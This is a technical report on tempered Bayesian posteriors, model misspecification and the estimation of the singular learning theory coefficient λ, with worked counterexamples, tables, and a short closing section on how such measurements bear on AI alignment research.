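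An unsuitable prior, undercounted copies or a likelihood that overstates the noise could each cause underfitting, so underfitting is compatible with the other explanations. It also occurs outside neural networks. *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that an untempered posterior clearly underfitted experimental data and that a temperature of 0.24 did better. But a higher exponent always improves a posterior's average fit to its own training data, so only new measurements could confirm that the posterior predicts better.

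### Choosing the temperature from data

The usual way to choose a temperature is to sample at several and compare the forecasts on held-out data. Ng and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which estimates η and the weights together by maximum likelihood in the tempered model:

$$p(y\mid x,\theta,\eta) = \frac{p(y\mid x,\theta)^\eta}{\int p(y'\mid x,\theta)^\eta\,dy'}$$

They stop training when the fit to a validation set stops improving, and sample once at the selected η. On the larger classifiers, this took about an eighth as long as searching over nine values of η. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same with both methods. The justification is mostly empirical, since their supporting theory covers only linear regression with normal noise.

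For a normal likelihood, the tempered model divides the noise variance by η, so in the running example the method would estimate η = 1/4. Averaging the tempered densities over the resulting posterior gives a forecast with variance 4.04, close to the true value of 4. Averaging the model's original densities over the same posterior gives a variance of only 1.04.

Ng and colleagues tested both kinds of forecast and found that their best exponents usually differed. The tempered densities generally gave better log loss in regression and on handwritten digits, but not on CIFAR-10. Classification also complicates the claim that tempering is just a different likelihood. The integral in the denominator becomes a sum over classes, and this sum depends on θ, so recovering the power posterior requires a different prior as well. With two classes and η = 3, the sum is 0.73 for a network that gives them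 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 for one that gives each 0.5. The implied prior therefore favours confident networks, and does so more strongly with each training input.

The best temperature also depends on how we score the forecasts. In Fortuin and co-authors' study, warmer posteriors tended to be better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated, even though T = 1 had the best accuracy and log loss.

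On its own, a large selected exponent is also weak evidence about the labels. In some of Ray and colleagues' regressions, methods that used held-out data to select the exponent chose an infinite one with a fixed probability, and otherwise chose one that shrank towards zero as the sample grew.

### Whether cold posteriors count against a smaller exponent

Ng and colleagues attribute much of the apparent conflict to different aims and data. Grünwald argues for η below 1 to make the posterior concentrate on the KL-optimal distribution, while the calibration rules concern the width of intervals. Experiments on Bayesian neural networks mostly score averaged forecasts on large data sets with almost no label noise. Concentration can even make such forecasts worse, because it loses the advantage of a good mixture.

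The difference in aims removes only part of the conflict, because a colder posterior also improved the individual networks in the experiment with noisy digits. But the theory doesn't imply that every wrong model needs a smaller exponent. The critical learning rate can exceed 1, and in the running example the direction in which to change η depends only on whether the model assumes too little noise or too much. Cold posteriors therefore refute the general advice to lower η whenever a model is wrong, but not the reasons for lowering it when the observations are noisier than the model assumes.

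The stronger claim, that cold posteriors work because the likelihood understates how informative the labels are, has only partial support. It holds exactly for a normal model whose variance is too large, and it may describe part of what happens with augmentation. Ng and colleagues also cite Bachmann and co-authors' finding that the best temperature depends on the amount of label noise, as this explanation predicts. But the effect also appears in games without human labels and is sensitive to the prior, which suggests that other causes contribute.

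An exponent that works for augmented photographs is therefore a poor guide to the exponent for other data. For example, passages cut from the same document usually contain less information than the same number of independent passages, which is a reason to choose η below 1.

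## When misspecification breaks the learning coefficient, and whether any exponent repairs it

Choosing η to forecast well does not settle whether sampling at some β measures complexity correctly. When the model is wrong, the theorems that connect the learning coefficient λ to the free energy also require the random variation in the parameters' log likelihood ratios to shrink along with their excess loss as they approach the optimum. Correct models and regular models always meet this condition. A neural network is singular and almost certainly misspecified, so it has neither guarantee. If the condition fails, sampling at a small enough β can still recover λ, but λ then no longer describes the free energy or the forecasts of the ordinary posterior.

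### Relatively finite variance

For an observation x, let

$$f(x,\theta) = \log\frac{p(x\mid\theta_0)}{p(x\mid\theta)}$$

be the amount by which θ's log loss exceeds that of the optimal θ₀. Its average under the true distribution q is the excess loss K(θ). In his 2012 paper on WBIC, Watanabe assumes that some constant C satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(x,\theta)^2\big] \le C\,K(\theta)$$

for every θ near the optimum. This is the condition of relatively finite variance. His 2010 paper uses a close relative, which Watanabe calls the renormalizable condition. It requires a positive constant A with

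$$K(\theta) \ge A\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

for every θ whose distribution is close to that of θ₀. Both conditions rule out directions in which the distribution changes quickly while the loss hardly rises. They are equivalent if f is bounded and the densities of the truth and the best member are within a constant factor of each other.

When the model is correct, its best member is the true distribution, so the second inequality holds with A = 1. It also holds when the model is regular, because the excess loss rises at least quadratically away from θ₀ and the divergence rises at most quadratically. Watanabe notes that the condition may hold or fail when the model is neither correct nor regular.

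One of Watanabe's experiments shows that λ can be estimated accurately even when a model is singular and misspecified. He simulated a regression with six inputs and six outputs, connected by a matrix of rank 3, and fitted models whose matrix was a product of two smaller ones. The models of rank 1 and 2 are misspecified, and they are singular because many pairs of matrices have the same product. With 500 observations, the estimates of λ averaged 5.50 for rank 1 and 9.93 for rank 2, against theoretical values of 5.5 and 10. Pairs with the same product give the same loss and the same distribution, so this redundancy does not violate the condition.

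### Where the free-energy proof uses it

On the observed data, θ's total excess loss is nK(θ) minus a random term with mean zero and variance n Var(f). The proof has to show that this random term does not dominate nK(θ).

Watanabe first changes coordinates so that K becomes a product of even powers, which he writes as u^(2k). A theorem of Hironaka's guarantees that such coordinates exist. The variance condition then implies that f contains u^k as a factor, and the total excess loss becomes

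$$\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i,\theta) = n u^{2k} - \sqrt n\,u^k\,\xi_n(u)$$

where ξₙ converges to a Gaussian process with bounded variance. With t = nu^(2k), the right-hand side is t − √t ξₙ, up to the sign of u^k. Where t is of order one, so is the noise. It therefore adds only a bounded random term to the free energy, and the term λ log n is unaffected. At inverse temperature β, the relevant quantity is t = nβu^(2k), and the noise term becomes √β √t ξₙ. It fades as β = 1/log n goes to zero.

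If the condition fails, u^k need not divide f. The noise can then be large where the average excess loss is still small, and the noise determines where the posterior concentrates. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024), the free energy then has a different asymptotic form.

### The same condition as a positive critical learning rate

Grünwald's central condition requires the average of e^(−ηf) to be at most 1 for every θ. If the log likelihood ratios are bounded, the condition holds for some positive η exactly when relatively finite variance holds.

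To see this, suppose |f| ≤ M throughout a compact parameter set, and take η ≤ 1/M. Since 1 − y + y²/3 ≤ e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y² whenever |y| ≤ 1, setting y = ηf and averaging gives

$$1-\eta K+\tfrac{\eta^2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}_q[f^2] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\eta f}\big] \;\le\; 1-\eta K+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}_q[f^2]$$

If E[f²] ≤ CK, the upper bound is at most 1 for every η ≤ 1/C, so the central condition holds. Conversely, if the central condition holds at η, the lower bound implies E[f²] ≤ (3/η)K. Watanabe's condition covers only parameters near the optimum, say those with K ≤ ε. Where K > ε, E[f²] ≤ M² ≤ (M²/ε)K, so the condition holds on the whole set with a larger constant.

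Learning theorists have a more general version of the variance condition, the Bernstein condition:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f^2] \le B\,K^{\kappa}, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

At κ = 1 this is Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) proves that the Bernstein and central conditions are equivalent for bounded losses, and that weaker versions of the central condition match smaller values of κ. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) gives a short proof of one direction, using the same upper bound on the exponential. The link to Watanabe's condition is this report's own derivation.

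Very close to the optimum, the smallest possible C also determines the largest admissible exponent. A second-order expansion gives the requirement η ≤ 2K/E[f²], so that exponent is 2/C. For a correct model, Watanabe's proof implies C = 2, which corresponds to a critical rate of 1. In the running example, where the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 4, a parameter at distance δ from μ has K = δ²/2 and E[f²] ≈ 4δ². So C = 8, and 2/C is the familiar 1/4.

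When losses are unbounded, the equivalence fails in both directions. In the Student-t version of the running example, where the critical rate is zero, relatively finite variance still holds if the observations have finite variance. Van Erven and colleagues describe problems in which the central condition holds and learning is fast even though the Bernstein condition fails. Unlike the central condition, the second moment also gives great weight to rare observations on which a member does far worse than θ₀.

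### Watanabe's counterexample

In the 2010 paper, Watanabe gives a model with a single parameter that violates the condition. The data are pairs (x, y) from a normal distribution with mean (0, 0) and identity covariance. The model has the same covariance, but its mean must lie on the curve

$$\big(a,\ \sqrt{a^4-a^2+1}\,\big)$$

The squared distance from the truth to this mean is a⁴ + 1, so the best member has a = 0 and mean (0, 1). Its divergence from the truth is 0.5 nats. Near a = 0 the curve almost follows a circle of radius 1 around the truth, so moving along the curve changes the model's predictions steadily but hardly changes their divergence from the truth.

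The log likelihood ratio is

$$f = \frac{a^4}{2} - a x - h(a)\,y, \qquad h(a)=\sqrt{a^4-a^2+1}-1$$

Its mean is a⁴/2, but its variance is a² + h(a)², which is close to a² for small a. The second moment is about 200 times the mean at a = 0.1 and about 20,000 times the mean at a = 0.01, so no constant C bounds this ratio for all a.

Because f is normally distributed, we can also calculate the central condition exactly:

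$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\eta f}\big] = \exp\Big\{-\frac{\eta a^4}{2}+\frac{\eta^2\,(a^2+h(a)^2)}{2}\Big\} \le 1 \iff \eta \le \frac{a^4}{a^2+h(a)^2} \approx a^2$$

At a = 0.1, the learning rate η must be below about 0.01, and at a = 0.01 it must be below about 0.0001. The bound goes to zero as a does, so the critical learning rate is zero. This happens without heavy tails, infinitely many parameters or a tie between different best distributions.

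Now consider what the posterior does with n observations. Let ξ₁ be √n times the sample mean of x, which is a standard normal variable. The largest terms in the total excess loss are

$$\frac{n a^4}{2} - \sqrt n\,a\,\xi_1$$

and the minimum is at a* = (ξ₁/(2√n))^(1/3). This estimate approaches zero only like n^(−1/6), and its excess loss, a*⁴/2, falls like n^(−2/3). Under Watanabe's usual law, the excess loss falls like 1/n. A hundredfold increase in data therefore reduces it by a factor of about 22 instead of 100.

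For example, suppose a million observations have a sample mean one standard error above zero in x and exactly zero in y. With a uniform prior on a between −1 and 1, the free energy is about 54 nats below the best member's total log loss. The population loss a⁴/2 has λ = 1/4, so the leading terms of the usual formula would put the free energy 3.5 nats above the best member's total log loss. WBIC is only about 2.4 nats too high, because the losses it averages already reflect the same overfitting. But its error grows in proportion to log n, contrary to the theorem.

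The 54-nat difference is also the amount by which the successive Bayesian forecasts outperform the best member, so this is hypercompression, even though the posterior concentrates on a = 0. This is consistent with Watanabe's formula for this example, which implies that at any fixed β below 2, the averaged forecast predicts better than the best member on average, by an amount of order n^(−2/3).

### How small β has to be

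Raising the likelihood to a power β multiplies both the average excess loss and the noise by β, but it also lets the posterior spread further. If the noise is negligible, the posterior covers values of a up to about (nβ)^(−1/4), where nβa⁴ is of order one. At that distance, the noise term is about

$$\beta\sqrt n\,(n\beta)^{-1/4} = \big(\beta\,n^{1/3}\big)^{3/4}$$

It becomes negligible only if β shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). At n = 1,000,000, n^(−1/3) is 0.01, while Watanabe's standard setting, 1/log n, is 0.072. More data make the standard setting worse, because 1/log n shrinks much more slowly than n^(−1/3).

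The values below use the same million observations and a flat prior. The first estimate of λ subtracts the loss at the fitted minimum, as a researcher with a trained network would. The second subtracts the loss at the true optimum, as in Watanabe's theorem.

| β | Estimate of λ from fitted minimum | Estimate of λ from true optimum | Excess loss of one posterior draw, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −59 | 0.000020 |
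| 0.072 (1/log n) | 0.54 | −3.8 | 0.000022 |
| 0.01 (n^(−1/3)) | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.000036 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.00025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

With exponent 1/log n, the first estimate tends to 1/2 as n grows. This value correctly describes the training loss around a*, where the noise has turned a quartic minimum into a quadratic one. The estimate approaches the population value of 1/4 only at much smaller exponents. The two-temperature estimator needs no reference loss but has the same problem, giving about 0.57 with exponents 1/log n and 1.5/log n.

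This example also weakens a natural check on λ estimates, which is whether they stay stable as β changes. The first estimate stays between 0.50 and 0.58 from β = 1 to β = 0.01, so a researcher might conclude that λ is about 1/2, twice its actual value. Stability is evidence about the shape of the training loss, which is a guide to the shape of the expected loss only if the noise is small enough.

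The last column shows that a draw from the posterior has about twelve times as much excess loss at β = 0.001 as at β = 1. An exponent suitable for measuring λ can therefore be a bad one for learning.

### The same power of n in Grünwald's theory

Grünwald and Mehta's results on vanishing exponents give the same threshold. The counterexample satisfies the Bernstein condition with κ = 1/2, because E[f²] is about a² and K is a⁴/2. For small η, the central condition then fails only slightly:

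$$\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\eta f}\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\eta a^2}{2}-\frac{a^4}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

Their bounds on excess loss add this violation to a complexity cost of order (log n)/(nη). Increasing η raises the first term and lowers the second, and the two balance at η of order ((log n)/n)^(1/3), which gives a bound of order ((log n)/n)^(2/3). Apart from the logarithm, this is Watanabe's rate of n^(−2/3).

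The agreement extends to other values of κ. If E[f²] is proportional to K^κ near the optimum, the noise at inverse temperature β is about β√n (nβ)^(−κ/2). It is negligible when β is much smaller than

$$n^{-(1-\kappa)/(2-\kappa)}$$

which is the rate at which Grünwald and Mehta let η shrink. At κ = 1 the power is zero, so any β that tends to zero works, including 1/log n. At κ = 1/2 the threshold is n^(−1/3), and at κ = 0 it is n^(−1/2). For learning, η should be near the threshold. For measuring λ, β should be well below it.

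### An exponent that works without the condition

A researcher rarely knows κ, but can choose β without it. In the 2012 paper, Watanabe uses the fact that on a compact parameter set the noise in the total loss is at most √n times a random quantity that stays bounded as n grows. If β√n tends to zero, the noise in the exponent therefore vanishes for all parameters at once, whatever κ is. If nβ also grows without limit, the sampled parameters approach the optimum and the estimate tends to λ. For example, β could shrink like n^(−2/3), so nβ grows like n^(1/3).

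The drawback of this rule is poor resolution, because it keeps nβ well below √n, which is 1,000 for a million observations. In the earlier one-weight example, where the excess loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, the estimate was close to the true λ only when nβ was about a million. Reaching that value under this rule would require n far above 10¹².

Chen and Murfet used an effective sample size of 10 for a large language model. This is small compared with √n for any realistic training set, which helps with noise. But the bounded random quantity can still be enormous for a model with billions of weights, and an effective sample size fixed at 10 never reaches the limit that defines λ.

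Even when such a β recovers the learning coefficient, the usual conclusions about model selection and prediction can fail. In the counterexample, a hot posterior correctly finds λ = 1/4, the exponent for the volume of good parameters. But the free energy of the ordinary posterior does not contain the leading correction (1/4) log n, and its forecasts do not have an excess loss of 1/(4n).

### Several best distributions

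Watanabe's 2010 and 2012 papers also assume that all optimal parameters give the same distribution. If two different distributions tie for best, the log likelihood ratio between them has mean zero and positive variance. The relatively finite variance condition therefore fails, and so does the central condition at every positive exponent. Van Erven and colleagues show that the central condition implies an essentially unique best predictor.

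In the fair-coin example, E[f²] is 1.92 while K is zero, which corresponds to κ = 0. The Bayesian forecasts' lead there is of order √n, compared with n^(1/3) in Watanabe's counterexample.

Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, say that the theory can still proceed without renormalizability, but that the mathematics becomes considerably harder. They cite a 2022 paper by Nagayasu and Watanabe on the free energy when the optimal distribution is not unique.

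Exact ties between different functions are probably rare in trained networks. (Permuting hidden units gives another optimal set of weights but the same function, so it causes no difficulty.) Near ties may be more common, and they have the same effect until the sample is large enough. If two solutions differ by 0.01 nats in expected log loss, and the difference on individual observations has standard deviation 1, then after n observations the better solution leads by 0.01n on average, with noise of about √n. The noise dominates until n is around 10,000.

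The tether used in local estimates of λ keeps out distant solutions with equal loss. It does not exclude a nearby valley like Watanabe's, along which the network's function changes but its expected loss stays almost constant. Such a valley could arise if a network is too small to learn both of two patterns and can gain accuracy on one by losing accuracy on the other.

### Functional variance as a warning sign

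Posterior samples can provide some evidence about whether the condition holds. The functional variance V is the sum of posterior variances used to define the singular fluctuation ν. At a fixed β, the average of V converges to 2ν/β in the renormalizable case. In Watanabe's counterexample, this average grows like n^(1/3), so 100 times as much data raises it by a factor of about 4.6. A researcher could therefore calculate V on nested subsets of the data and check whether it keeps growing.

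At hotter settings, one can vary β on a single data set instead. Under relatively finite variance, βV stays bounded as nβ increases. In the counterexample, once the noise is negligible, βV grows like √(nβ), so it doubles when nβ quadruples.

Both checks can mislead in a neural network. V also changes when the sampler moves from one scale of the loss to another, and a strong tether can keep V from growing by restricting the weights. Continued growth over a wide range is a reason to doubt the usual law, but a stable value does not show that the condition holds.

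One of Watanabe's results still holds in the counterexample. The gap between the averaged forecast's loss on new data and its loss on the training data is still about βV/n, even though both losses differ from L(θ₀) by amounts of order n^(−2/3). WAIC therefore remains a good estimate of predictive loss even when λ and ν no longer determine that loss.

### When the condition holds but recovery is slow

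A model can meet the variance condition and still need more data than a realistic sample provides. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression with all 50 variables is regular, so near the KL-optimal distribution, the second moment of the excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. The ratio of second moment to mean is 4 for changes in the slopes, because the actual noise variance is twice the assumed one among the points that inform them. It is largest, at 5, for changes in the variance parameter.

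By this measure, the regression is less misspecified than the running example, where C is 8, but Grünwald and van Ommen found slow recovery in it.

The constant is also 5 with 100 variables, although recovery then took even longer. The constant describes only a small neighbourhood of the optimum, and early in the experiment the posterior is outside it, spread over poorly determined coefficients. Watanabe's expansion applies once the posterior has reached that neighbourhood, but it doesn't give the sample size at which this happens. The random term that the expansion treats as bounded can also be very large when the number of parameters is comparable to n.

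## What tempering changes in claims about the complexity of networks

A researcher who reports a low learning coefficient for a trained network may be making any of three claims. The first is that many weight settings near this solution predict almost as well. The second is that a Bayesian posterior would favour such solutions over more complex ones, and the third is that ordinary training favours them. For the first claim, the exponent β used in the measurement sets the scale at which the sampler explores the loss. For the second, the posterior's exponent η sets how much extra loss a simpler solution can have and still be favoured. For the third, the optimizer has no exponent, unless its noise happens to approximate sampling from a posterior.

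### How much loss a unit of λ is worth

A fixed η cannot change λ. Tempering multiplies the excess loss K by η, and the parameters with ηK < ε are those with K < ε/η. With multiplicity 1, their prior volume is

$$V(\varepsilon/\eta) \approx c\,\eta^{-\lambda}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

so the constant changes but the exponent is still λ.

What changes is the weight of λ against the loss. The free-energy integral around a single solution θ*, with nη in place of n, gives

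$$F_\eta(\theta^*) \approx \eta n L_n(\theta^*) + \lambda\log(\eta n)$$

up to terms that stay bounded. The region with the lower local free energy has more posterior probability. Lowering η from 1 to 0.25 divides the first term by four but takes only 1.39λ off the second, which helps the simpler solution. One unit of λ is worth log(ηn)/(ηn) nats of loss per observation.

Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.001 nats lower than another but a λ that is 10 higher. The posterior switches to the more accurate solution when the effective sample size N = ηn satisfies

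$$0.001\,N = 10\log N$$

which happens near N = 117,000. At η = 1 that takes 117,000 observations. At η = 0.25 it takes 467,000, and if the exponent follows Watanabe's β = 1/log n it takes about 1.67 million.

These figures ignore the constants in the volumes. If the region around the simpler solution is larger by an extra factor of e¹⁰, the switch happens roughly 11,000 effective observations later. Two regions of a large network could easily differ by a much larger factor.

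The figures also leave out noise in the training data. At the switch, the accurate solution leads by 117 nats on average. If the difference in loss on a single observation has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the noise in that lead at η = 1 is about 342 nats, so either solution could be ahead. At η = 0.25 the noise at the switch is 171 nats, and at β = 1/log n it is 90. A smaller exponent makes the comparison at the switch more reliable because the switch comes later, when there is more data to average over. For a given data set, the exponent shrinks the lead and its noise by the same factor.

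The switch would be much sharper under relatively finite variance, the condition that the variation in log likelihood ratios shrinks along with the excess loss. If the accurate solution is the model's optimum and the condition holds with C = 2, the value near the optimum of a correct model, the noise is at most about 15 nats.

### What different exponents favour

For the same two solutions and one million observations, the common choices of exponent give very different answers:

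| Exponent | Effective sample size | Extra loss worth 10 units of λ, in nats | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | More accurate |
| η = 0.25 | 250,000 | 0.00050 | More accurate |
| β = 1/log n | 72,400 | 0.0015 | Simpler |
| Coarsened posterior, α = 1,000 | 999 | 0.069 | Simpler |

The coarsened posterior, which allows for corrupted data, never switches to the more accurate solution. Its effective sample size cannot exceed α, which is 1,000 here, and the switch requires an effective sample size of 117,000. Not switching is reasonable under the coarsened posterior's assumptions, since this α allows for an average corruption of 0.001 nats, exactly the difference in loss between the two solutions.

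At β = 1/log n, most of the sampled networks would be near the simpler solution, even though the ordinary posterior (η = 1) favours the accurate one by about 860 nats. So a distribution sampled for measurement doesn't show which solution the ordinary posterior favours.

The exponent η matters far less if two solutions fit equally well. The simpler one then leads at every large effective sample size ηn, by the difference in λ times log(ηn). With a million observations and a difference of 10 in λ, lowering η from 1 to 0.25 reduces this lead only from 138 to 124 nats.

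When the model is misspecified, a smaller η can still make the Bayesian claim easier to defend. The local free-energy formula describes a posterior that is concentrated near a few solutions. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, the ordinary posterior stayed spread over bad members of the model at moderate sample sizes, and a smaller η made it concentrate sooner. But a smaller η also changes the trade-off between loss and complexity, and the analyst has to defend the new trade-off separately.

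Tempering also weakens the link between a low λ and good predictions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that this link is appealing because the ordinary posterior increasingly concentrates on the solutions with the smallest λ, which also predict best. But when η is not 1, the excess loss of the averaged forecast also depends on the singular fluctuation ν. Suppose one solution has λ = 50 and ν = 40, and another has λ = 60 and ν = 60. At η = 1, their excess losses are 50/n and 60/n. At η = 0.25, if ν stays the same, they are 80/n and 60/n, so the solution with the higher λ predicts better.

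### How estimates vary with temperature

Dividing an estimate of λ by the nβ used also gives the sampled networks' average excess loss over the trained network, because the estimator multiplies that excess by nβ. At the nβ = 10 that Chen and Murfet used for Pythia-6.9B, an estimate of 20 would mean that the sampled networks were on average 2 nats worse per observation than the trained one, which lowers the probability of a typical observation by a factor of about seven. At nβ = 1,000, the same estimate would mean that they were only 0.02 nats worse.

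Researchers have published little about how estimates for language models change between such settings. Chen and Murfet (2025) wrote that studies of transformers had not examined the effect of β much beyond choosing sampler settings. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) derives λ from the rate at which curvature vanishes near a solution. It lists a theoretical account of how λ and its multiplicity vary with β among the open problems.

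Ferry and colleagues made the most systematic measurements in a study of low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a network by adding a trainable low-rank matrix to a frozen weight matrix. In one experiment, they took a network with four hidden layers of 24 units each, trained on upright handwritten digits, and adapted it to 500 digits rotated by 25 degrees. In another, they adapted a linearized version of RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers, to rate the similarity of 512 pairs of sentences. They varied the temperature so that nβ ranged from about 8 to about 800.

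In the digit network, most estimates agreed with a prediction from local curvature, but those for the first adapted layer did not. If the data constrained every direction of the low-rank update, the values would be 320 for the first layer and 160 for each of the others. All the estimates were far below these values. In RoBERTa, the corresponding value is 6,112, and every estimate was below 256.

The sample size helps explain this gap. In a linearized regression, 512 observations can constrain at most 512 directions, and each constrained direction adds at most 1/2 to the estimate. The RoBERTa estimates therefore depend on both the model and the size of the fine-tuning set, and more data could raise them.

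A simpler experiment shows that an estimate can fall below λ when the sampler cannot resolve the loss. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 to 500 observations each. The estimates were below the value he expected from theory, half the degree, and fell further when he confined the inputs to a narrower interval. He suggests that different coefficients can give the same function on a restricted interval, which would make the model singular.

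That explanation cannot be right. Two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points, so the model is regular on any interval, and λ is half the number of coefficients. The more likely cause is that many coefficients hardly affect the loss. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature in the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ under a normal likelihood with variance 1. Lakkapragada used a tether of strength 1, so nβ would have to be about 22 million for this coefficient to add even half of its full contribution. With 500 observations and β no greater than 1, nβ is at most 500. Polynomials of degree 500 or more also have more coefficients than there are observations, so the training loss is completely flat in some directions.

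These estimates are badly wrong as claims about λ itself, but they may be reasonable as descriptions of how many coefficients noticeably affect the predictions. The researcher has to decide which of the two the number is meant to be.

### Whether rankings survive

Comparisons between networks may be more robust than the estimated values. In another of Lakkapragada's experiments, the network multiplied its 100 inputs by two matrices, and he varied the rank r of their product. Theory gives λ = 100r − r²/2. The corresponding terms of his fitted curve, 87.3r − 0.43r², are 11–13% lower at every rank from 1 to 100, but they put the networks in the right order. Ferry and colleagues' estimates for the digit network fell steadily from the first layer to the fourth. Neither experiment tested whether the order holds across temperatures, because Lakkapragada used one set of sampler settings for all the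 ranks, and Ferry and colleagues centred all their estimators on β = 1/log n.

Rankings can reverse even with a perfect sampler. Compare the earlier one-weight example, whose excess loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, with a network that has two weights and excess loss u⁶ + v⁶. Without a tether, the two-weight network's estimate is 1/3 at every temperature:

| nβ | 0.01w² + w⁴ | u⁶ + v⁶ | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
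| 100 | 0.27 | 0.33 | One-weight network |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.33 | Two-weight network |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.33 | Two-weight network |

The choice of β could also affect comparisons between checkpoints, the copies of a network that researchers save during training. Chen and Murfet argue that a larger β makes the estimate sensitive to rarer patterns. Suppose a late checkpoint differs from an early one mainly in having learned pairs that occur once in a million words. The two could have nearly equal estimates at a small nβ and clearly different ones at a larger nβ. No published sweep appears to have tested this.

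Estimates of λ can also depend on the scale of the weights. In networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs, we can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing the function or the true λ. But the tether and the sampler's noise act equally on all weights, so their effect depends on the scale. Furman and Lau found that such rescaling left estimates unchanged only when they adjusted the sampler's step in each direction. Without that adjustment, a difference between two networks' estimates may partly reflect the size of their weights.

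### Why gradient descent is not a posterior sampler

Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on random batches of data. Levine points out that Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. An optimizer that stops at the first good solution does not compare the volumes of parameter space around different solutions, so the fact that a Bayesian posterior favors low λ does not by itself imply that training does.

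The best reply is that random batches add noise, and noisy descent can resemble sampling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mandt and co-authors showing that descent with a constant step size can often be approximated by a tempered posterior. Levine adds that Khan and Rue derived gradient descent and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule.

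Consider a weight whose loss has curvature h. If the step size is s, each batch contains B observations, and the gradient varies across observations with variance g, then the weight settles into random motion around the minimum with variance of about sg/(2Bh). A power posterior has variance 1/(nβh). The two match if

$$n\beta = \frac{2B}{s\,g}$$

The size of the training set does not appear on the right-hand side. With B = 100, s = 0.01 and g = 1, the effective sample size is 20,000. If the optimizer really sampled at that temperature, it would favour the simpler of the two solutions above no matter how much data we collected. Raising B to 1,000 would raise the effective sample size to 200,000, and the optimizer would favour the more accurate solution. The training settings would then determine the relevant exponent, and we could not predict the outcome from Grünwald's η or Watanabe's β.

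The resemblance between gradient descent and a tempered posterior fails in the directions that matter most for λ. In a correct model, the variance of the gradient at the optimum equals the curvature, so g = h. With B = 100 and s = 0.01, a direction with curvature 1 then behaves as if nβ were 20,000, and one with curvature 0.01 as if nβ were 2 million, so no single temperature describes both. Flat directions, along which neither the loss nor its gradient ever changes, make λ small. Plain gradient descent does not move along them at all, while a posterior spreads out.

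Even a true sampler can take a long time to move from one solution to another. Cullen and colleagues therefore ask separately which solution a posterior favours and when training reaches it. They study grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to predict new ones. The data set stays the same size throughout training, so the Bayesian switch at a critical sample size cannot explain this change.

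For networks with one hidden layer and squared activations, λ can be derived exactly under certain conditions. If such a network learns addition modulo a prime p, each hidden unit of a generic solution adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, up to a maximum that depends on p. In experiments, the estimated λ followed the onset of generalization and correlated with how severe the grokking was. These results support using λ to monitor training, but they do not establish that a lower λ caused the networks to generalize.

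Lakkapragada tried to predict when networks grok. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and analysed the 168 that grokked. Borrowing from the theory of chemical reactions, he hypothesised that the logarithm of the waiting time before grokking depends linearly on the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped downwards but explained little of the variation. He treats the downward slope as support, but his equation implies an upward slope if the effective inverse temperature is positive. In a second experiment with 60 small networks, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

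The analogy also leaves out the height of the energy barrier between two states, which the waiting time depends on in chemistry. Lakkapragada used only the difference between the states, and lists a method of estimating the barriers as future work. Until such a method exists, the claim that training favours low λ rests on experiments that count where training ends up.

### Learning coefficients in alignment arguments

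AI alignment researchers want to predict how a system will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Two networks can have the same loss but rely on different internal mechanisms, and researchers cannot distinguish them with a test drawn from the training distribution. Levine regards the geometry of the loss as a possible way to do so. *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 paper by Pepin Lehalleur and co-authors, connects this geometry to alignment, and its subtitle states that alignment requires understanding how data shapes structure and generalization. Chen and Murfet cite the paper for the view that studying the loss landscape and its relation to the data is a promising route to applications in AI safety.

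Some researchers track the estimated λ during training and look for jumps, on the hypothesis that each jump marks the formation of new internal structure. According to Levine, they have done this mostly in fairly small networks and with only preliminary validation, although related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model. This use of λ needs only a consistent measurement, so keeping nβ and the tether fixed across checkpoints may be enough to detect a change, even if the estimate is far from the true λ and the network never behaves like a posterior.

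Description length provides another argument that does not depend on how training works. Shirodkar describes work by Urdshals and co-authors from 2025 that defines the number of bits needed to describe a singular solution and agrees with the classical formula in regular models. The basic argument is short. Suppose we send someone the weights accurately enough that the excess loss is at most ε, and then send n observations encoded with those weights. Compared with using the best weights for free, the expected extra cost is about

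$$\lambda\log\frac1\varepsilon + n\varepsilon$$

which is smallest at ε = λ/n, where it is approximately λ log n. A lower λ therefore allows a shorter message. No member of the model has to be true, and the relatively finite variance condition is unnecessary because the result is only an upper bound. In Watanabe's counterexample, for instance, the free energy was far below that bound.

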